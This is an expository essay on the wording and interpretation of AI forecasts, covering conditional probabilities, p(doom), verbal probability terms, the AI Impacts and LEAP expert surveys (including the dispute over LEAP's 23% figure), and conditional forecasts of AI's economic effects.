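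The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts were for what would actually happen, but some of the forecasters were assuming the fastest feasible development. The group then chose the "technically feasible" condition for all its forecasts, because it considered that more informative than guessing how much governments might slow AI development.

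A reader who wants to know what will actually happen also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone will arrive before 2028 if nobody slows development. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the technology haven't changed.

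### The time span and "p(doom)"

A risk also grows with the period it covers. If a disaster has a constant 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that it happens in that time is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 10% over 5 years, 40% over 25 years and 78% over 75 years. Three people who each gave one of these percentages would seem to range from optimistic to pessimistic, although they held the same belief.

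Two people can also give the same probability but disagree about the annual risk. A 10% chance over ten years corresponds to about 1% a year, while a 10% chance over a hundred years corresponds to about 0.1%.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first surpasses people, and then either cause a disaster or pass, might give nearly the same probability for 25 years as for 75. It helps to state this belief too, because listeners need it to convert a probability for one period into a probability for another.

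These problems are worst with "p(doom)", informal shorthand for the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. People often exchange these figures without specifying an outcome or an end date. "Doom" could mean the moment when human decisions can no longer change the course of events, the moment when AI is visibly in charge, or the moment when everyone is dead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates these moments in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he lists several events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines.

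Someone might give a 30% chance that AI will have taken control from humanity by 2100, a 10% chance that it will have killed everyone by 2100, and a 5% chance that it will have killed everyone by 2035. These estimates are consistent, and the same person could honestly report a p(doom) of 30%, 10% or 5%. A low figure is also ambiguous, as A's and B's were. The person giving it may be confident that developers can make superhuman AI safe, or may doubt that anyone will build it soon.

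*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes two of Christiano's estimates. It summarizes the first as a 50% chance that things will "end disastrously" if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This estimate includes a condition, but it has no end date and leaves open what counts as a disaster. The second, which it quotes in Patel's wording, is more complete. Without any slowing down, there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

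The second estimate states a condition, an event and a time span, so people can argue about it much more usefully. It is still easy to misread, because the event is an AI being able to overthrow a government, and an AI with that ability might not use it. A headline about a "1 in 3 chance of an AI coup within a year" would be wrong even though it used the right number.

### Words for time and probability

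Forecasters often avoid numbers and describe their timelines as "short" or "long". These words are relative to what other people expect, which is why the label for 10 to 20 years could change from "short" to "long". To show how bold an early date once seemed, Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls that in 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

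At that time the labels also stood for opposing policies. People with short timelines wanted researchers and governments to start preparing at once, because the work could take decades, while people with long timelines preferred to work on existing problems, such as bias and surveillance. An official who now hears that a respected expert has long timelines may conclude that preparations can wait, even though the expert is giving the same timeline that people once cited as a reason to start immediately.

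Phrases such as "long timelines" also mean different things to different groups. A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had shortened only in technology circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". A speaker who said "long timelines" to both groups in 2025 would have conveyed two very different dates, although AI has advanced a great deal since then and the physicists might not laugh today.

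Even official definitions of probability words conflict. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55–80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses it for anything above 66%, so a 60% chance is "likely" only by the agencies' definition. The agencies call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the IPCC calls it only "unlikely".

Most readers don't know these definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader takes it to mean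 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

People who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. When the researchers printed the official range in brackets after the word, the average rose to 66%. It reached only about 40% when readers had to click on a link or hover over the word to see the range, partly because around half of them never did. Readers' best estimates also varied more for "unlikely" than for "likely", which matters for AI because forecasters often apply "unlikely" to catastrophes. Budescu (2016) describes a much larger test of the IPCC's terms, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Wintle and colleagues note that numbers in brackets also helped in Budescu's earlier experiments.

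Wintle's participants were volunteers, just over half of them from Australia. None of the sentences they read concerned AI, but there is no obvious reason why "likely" would be clearer in a forecast about AI. Giving a percentage is easy, but it only clarifies the probability, so "a 10% chance of doom" is still as vague about doom as "doom is unlikely".

A forecast stated in numbers can still be paraphrased loosely. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) quotes Lifland and colleagues' range of 35–65%, which is centred on an even chance, summarises it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, and argues that this is not likely. A forecaster at the lower end of the range would agree, because an event with a 35% chance will probably not happen. Tadepalli also has substantive objections, including that faster progress in AI research may not carry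 over to other fields, but the summary makes the two sides look further apart than their probabilities might be. Lifland and colleagues invited the simplification with their post's subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

### How wide and how exact a forecast should be

Ord recommends broad distributions for two reasons. Well-informed people from many fields have disagreed about AI timelines for years, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. Many of those people also have broad distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be reasonable. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected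 the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Two broad distributions could still lead two people to different decisions about writing a book. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to be written, published and noticed. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book loses about a fifth of its expected value, which may leave it well worth writing. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures would have implied a loss of about half.

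The case for breadth is weaker if some forecasters have much better evidence than others, because averaging then dilutes that evidence. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. However, this also supports Ord's caution. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, in which case the model may have been less wrong than it seemed. But if the estimate is right, experienced forecasters using a detailed model were badly overconfident about the very near future.

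A further objection is that even a distribution spread over a century assigns an exact probability to every year, and nobody has evidence that precise. A forecaster may have good reason to think that a median of 2060 is too late, but none to prefer 2036 to 2039, so publishing "2037" claims knowledge that the forecaster lacks. Wintle and colleagues report that many organisations prefer words because they fear that numbers would give an "illusion of rigor". Members of a Canadian intelligence unit at first resisted adding numbers to their reports, for fear of seeming to have measured something scientifically, but they became used to it.

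Forecasters can meet the objection and still use numbers by giving ranges. "My median is somewhere between 2035 and 2040" is less exact than "2037" but much clearer than "fairly soon". They can also adjust a model's probabilities when these seem overconfident. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead considered the model overconfident about when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead lowered the probability of reaching that point by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

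Ranges are harder to score than single percentages once the date has passed, and a forecaster can make them so wide that almost any outcome fits. They also need a label, since "35–65%" could mean that several people gave different figures or that one person could not settle on a figure.

Rough ranges are often enough to find a disagreement. If A gives a 40–60% chance of rapid progress and a 10–30% chance of harm if it happens, A's overall chance of harm is between about 5% and 19%. If B gives 5–15% for rapid progress and 80–100% for harm, B's overall chance is between about 6% and 17%. The difference between their original overall estimates, 11.0% and 10.8%, is not meaningful. But A's highest estimate of the chance of harm from rapid progress is 30% and B's lowest is 80%, so they clearly disagree about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

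## Survey evidence: how the wording changes the answer

A forecaster's answer also depends on the wording of the question. The best evidence comes from surveys in which researchers gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compared their answers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI would outperform people and what would follow. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first survey, which 352 people answered. The second had 738 respondents. For the third, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals, up from two, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

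In the third survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each person saw a randomly chosen version of many questions. Each version therefore went to a similar mix of optimists and pessimists, so any large difference between the groups' answers probably came from the question rather than the people.

One group of 1,714 people estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which it called full automation of labor. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance, from the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

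| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These gaps are hard to justify. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not know the cause. The two questions differed in several ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further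 away than thinking about "tasks" does. The experiment shows that these differences together change the answer, but AI Impacts would have to vary them one at a time to find out which is responsible.

Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when the machines would be adopted. Sarma and colleagues read the question that way, since they describe full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment". Respondents in a hurry could probably miss the instruction too, given that specialists writing about the survey did.

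AI Impacts also estimated the time indirectly. It asked researchers how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks than to the 93 years from the one about occupations, although a simple projection of past progress is hardly a reliable check.

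### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents also received one of two question formats. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats measure the same probability distribution, so a person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance within 17 years would put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more.

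The people who named years reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years, and the people who named probabilities reached it after 34. The second figure comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to each person's three answers, because nobody in that group had to name a 50% date. This difference is larger than some differences between groups of respondents. For example, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. In all three surveys, asking for probabilities produced later dates.

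The published date of 2047 gives both question formats equal weight. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have published a date of roughly 2040 or 2057, depending on which it used, even though it surveyed the same population in the same month.

Trends in the forecast dates are more reliable than the dates themselves, provided the questions stay the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Both surveys used both question formats, so the formats cannot explain the move, even though the difference between them is larger, at 17 years. In 2023, even the longer of the two formats' answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

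### Three questions about extinction

The 2023 survey had three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. Each respondent saw one version.

| Cause named in the question | Time span | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | No limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | No limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
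| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction. Someone might also use an obedient AI to design a pathogen. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, yet respondents gave it a higher probability on average. The gap is bigger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, and it was in the same direction in the 2022 survey. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

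The 100-year limit made little difference. It lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, and left the median unchanged. Perhaps respondents thought nearly all the danger lay within 100 years, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and they would have very different implications for converting the answer into a risk per decade.

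Nearly all the respondents also answered a broader question. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, they divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This figure should have been higher than 16.2%, because the category includes more than extinction and assuming that such AI exists should raise the estimated risk, if it changes it at all. Having to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes may have lowered the figure.

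Grace and colleagues consider the answers mostly consistent, because every median was 5% or 10%. That is reasonable if the question is only whether AI researchers take the danger seriously. The answers are less useful for telling whether researchers think the risk is nearer 5% or 10%, because that difference depends as much on how the questions were worded as on what the researchers believe.

### Which wording is right

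Experiments like these can show how much answers depend on the question, but not which version is right. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in forecasting research about which format produces more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two. This average is a compromise, and both versions could be far from the truth.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. This is some evidence in favour of wordings that produce early dates. But a wording might produce early dates only because respondents misunderstood it, and then its accuracy would be luck.

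The experiments also did not test whether precise wording reduces disagreement, because AI Impacts compared two defined milestones rather than a defined milestone with a vague one. Respondents' dates for high-level machine intelligence varied widely even though they were all given the same definition. Many seem not to have realised how much they disagreed, as only 10% thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when it would arrive.

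Comparing different surveys is even riskier, because both the definitions and the respondents differ. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts required machines to do every task, and at lower cost. Other things being equal, easier milestones should get earlier dates, so a reader who compares the three medians could mistake a difference in definition for a difference in opinion. Readers can also misjudge how old a survey is. Müller and Bostrom collected their answers in 2012 and 2013, but a copy of the paper went online again in August 2025.

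AI Impacts has also carried out a survey for 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon" in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2047 figure from that survey therefore reflects what AI researchers thought in October 2023, before the rapid progress since then, rather than what they think now.

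### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer the surveys. The surveys are meant to be monthly, though the eighth did not finish until May 2026.

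Most of the questions are about something measurable, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. The experts' median forecast for that share was 7%. The experts still disagreed when the questions were precise. Where forecasters could express their uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

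The kind of expert made little difference, however. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, and only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. This suggests that computer scientists and economists disagree in public partly because, as Sarma and colleagues observed, they usually forecast different things. However, the institute did not ask the same people a vague version of the questions for comparison.

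One of the first questions was less concrete. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and covered only what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student, do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and plan and book a week's family holiday. Its songs can match those from a major record label, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The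 moderate scenario lies between the two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) addresses the further question of how AI progress would affect the economy.

### The dispute over the 23% figure

The panelists had to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The report, published on 10 November 2025, presented these figures as probabilities, stating that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

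Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The first complaint was about the choice of scenarios. Bouchard considered even the slow one "extremely aggressive" because it described something close to AGI, and thought the lowest option should have been one in which progress more or less stopped. A panelist who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow" as the closest of the three, but Bouchard was concerned about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards figures or options they have just seen. If the slowest option already includes robots that load dishwashers, respondents may come to see that as the least they should expect.

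Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and made the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes. People also disagreed about how capable AI already was, and some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The report had summarised that scenario as progress levelling off close to current capabilities, which was very different from Bouchard's reading. Another commenter argued that the question mixed up two disagreements, about how good AI was in 2025 and about how fast it would improve.

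Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, defended the scenarios by noting that the experts had given the slow one only 28%, so most of them evidently did not think it demanded too much. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks in its surveys, for example, it would not have learned that asking about occupations moved the date by 69 years. Bouchard also cited an earlier study by the institute in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues call this an extreme case. They note that the respondents were college graduates and suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might make them less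 susceptible.

Bouchard was right that the answers could not rule out anchoring. The claim that the slow scenario was too ambitious has held up less well, at least for intellectual work. In that scenario, AI in 2030 "rarely" finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, but AI systems have already proved major mathematical results. The scenario's household robots may still prove too ambitious. In December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable one until mid-2032.

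Bouchard also complained that the report had dropped the words "best matching" when it gave the results. The chance that the rapid scenario will be the closest of three differs from the chance that it will happen as described. Murphy accepted this and promised to revise the report.

On 20 November, Bouchard added a third and more fundamental complaint, that the panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

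The forum writer titotal worked through the mathematics. To predict the average share of votes for "rapid", a panelist has to combine three beliefs: how likely rapid progress is, how many panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and how many would choose it if it did not. The calculation again uses the law of total probability. An example with three invented panelists shows what can go wrong.

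| | Panelist 1 | Panelist 2 | Panelist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 86% | 100% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| Calculation | (0.1 × 0.86) + (0.9 × 0.16) | (0.23 × 1) + (0.77 × 0) | (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.05) |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% | 23% |

All three would answer 23%, but the third thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the first does. Only the second's answer equals their probability of rapid progress, because they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

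Even Panelist 2 might not have answered 23%. That panelist thinks either everybody will choose "rapid" or nobody will, and that nobody is more likely, so someone with this view could sensibly answer 0% when asked what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute scored forecasts by squared error, which makes the best answer the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, here 23%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been the median outcome, 0%. Few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a survey after reading three and a half pages of scenarios.

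The institute asked about panelists' votes because anyone will be able to count them in 2030, even though people may disagree about which scenario came true. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The expected share of 23% can also be read as the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", but most readers wanted a different figure, the probability that AI would progress rapidly.

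At least one panelist, David Mathers, had misread the question. He had told Bouchard to take the 23% seriously as a probability, but admitted he had missed that the question asked for a percentage of the panel. He called this decent evidence that the question was "too confusing to be useful". By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

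The correction made the report accurate about what the institute had asked, but it could not show what the panelists had meant. Some probably predicted a share of votes while others gave their own probability of rapid progress, and the average mixes the two. The mistake affected one of the 18 questions and did not affect the forecasts of electricity use and similar quantities, but that question was important because it came closest to asking how fast AI would progress overall. Titotal suggested asking panelists separately for their own probability and for their prediction of the panel's verdict, so that the institute could score the prediction and still have the probability.

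### AGI and its impact: the panel's forecasts in spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used an unusually detailed definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives two requirements for a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

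The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert answered 80%. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition that a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out. Multiplying it by the 80% chance of that agreement gives an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2050, so by these figures AGI will probably not have arrived by then. The unconditional chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years later than the conditional one. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may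 not be the median expert on the other.

The institute's heading comes close to this mistake. It mentions the period before 2100 but then gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below. A footnote also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating somebody at the 90th percentile, and "the vast majority" is vaguer than 90%. Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in human superforecasters, made a similar complaint about an earlier survey. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it argued that the institute's blog post had lost nuance from the full report.

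LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, while AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. One would expect LEAP's date to be earlier, because its survey came after three years of fast progress and its definition is in most respects easier to satisfy, since it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. But the panels consist of different people, and LEAP's question also requires a majority of experts to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years. The two medians therefore can't show whether expert opinion has changed.

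The same survey asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

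That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. But the experts' AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039, so most of the impact they expect by 2040 does not depend on AGI as the survey defines it. A reader who took the AGI date as the date when these experts expect AI to start transforming society would be off by at least a decade.

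The institute had asked the same question about impact nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Overall, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. These changes are small, but the wording and the respondents were the same both times, so they are better evidence of changing opinion than any comparison between LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys.

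## Conditional forecasts: separating AI progress from its economic effects

An economist who predicts that AI will add little to growth may expect either little progress in AI or rapid progress but slow adoption. Karger and colleagues designed a survey to distinguish these two views. They argue that every economic forecast about AI combines a forecast of capability with one of adoption. Debates often mix in a third question, about what governments should do.

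### The survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They usually group the company employees and policy researchers together as 52 "AI experts". The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only 2.5% of the economists and AI experts they contacted are in the final sample. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent.

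Respondents first estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030, using the same three scenarios as LEAP. The question asked how likely each scenario was to get the most votes from an expert panel, which avoided LEAP's confusion between votes and probabilities. However, it also showed respondents LEAP's average answers, which may have anchored their own.

The main economic questions covered growth in gross domestic product (GDP), total factor productivity, labour force participation and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

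For each outcome, respondents gave an unconditional forecast and three conditional ones, which assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The gap between a person's forecasts under slow and rapid progress is a rough guide to how much they think AI progress affects the outcome, but the researchers caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

The forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, but the growth forecast for "2050" is the annual average from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. A LEAP participant who writes at Bayesian Investor noted that a similar LEAP question had covered 2030 to 2050. They thought growth was more likely to speed up than slow down, so they would have given a higher figure for the last five years than for the whole period.

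### What each group expects

The table gives average probabilities for AI progress and median forecasts for the economy. For comparison, US economic growth averaged 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, and labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
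|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups largely agree about AI progress, but AI experts expect much more growth from rapid progress than economists do. Summaries of the study can hide this difference. In its abstract, "experts" forecast growth of around 4% under rapid progress, which is the median for economists and AI experts together. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that describes the study as one of "economists and AI experts" but gives 3.5%, the figure for economists alone.

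Karger and colleagues also estimate that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. Economists expect labour force participation of 59.2% after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. That difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million of today's 270 million people aged 16 and over, which the researchers round down. These people would leave the labour force, some perhaps by choice. The estimate is also sensitive to the weighting. Without it, the economists' median for participation after rapid progress would have been 58%, not 55%.

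It may seem odd that economists give a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still expect ordinary growth. Their conditional forecasts explain why. For 2025–2029, their median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid, and their average probabilities for the three scenarios were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Weighting the forecasts by these probabilities gives

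(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their unconditional median. If the chance of rapid progress were 50% and the other two shrank in proportion, the result would rise only to 2.8%. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the calculation shows how little these economists' growth forecasts depend on their views about AI progress. It also shows an advantage of conditional forecasts. Anyone who thinks that events since February 2026 have made rapid progress more likely can change the probabilities and keep the rest.

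In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were very unsure about growth under rapid progress, which the medians don't show. Their typical 80% interval for 2045–2049 ran from 1% to 7% a year.

The public and economists made similar forecasts but preferred different policies. Among the public, 57.1% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists, even though the public was slightly more optimistic about participation. The two groups would probably still disagree about the guarantee even if they fully agreed about AI's economic effects.

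### How the researchers divided up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance to find out whether forecasters disagree mainly about AI progress or about its effects. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from their mean. The researchers combined all the forecasters' probability distributions into one and split its variance into four parts:

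Total variance = each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario + disagreement between forecasters about the outcome within a scenario + each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen + disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen

The second part represents disagreement about effects, and the fourth represents disagreement about AI progress. The other two measure how unsure individual forecasters are.

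In the first of two hypothetical pairs of economists, both expect 6% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%. In the second pair, both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other expects 9%. Each economist's forecast for each scenario has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

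| Part of the variance | First pair: disagree about progress | Second pair: disagree about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 2.70 |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.64 | 0 |
| Total | 4.36 | 7.06 |

The overall growth forecasts look much alike, at 2.4% and 4.0% in the first pair and 2.3% and 4.1% in the second.

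The next table gives the results for the 69 economists, apart from a few whose forecasts the researchers could not reconcile with one another.

| Outcome | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
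| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 comes from individual economists' uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. The same pattern holds for AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about how fast AI will progress.

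### How far the result holds

The method is biased toward attributing variance to disagreement about effects. In the invented example, the gap between overall forecasts is almost the same in both pairs, but disagreement contributes 2.70 to the variance for the second pair and only 0.64 for the first. A simpler comparison avoids this bias and supports the same conclusion. Economists whose probability of rapid progress was above the median predicted only slightly higher growth overall than the rest did.

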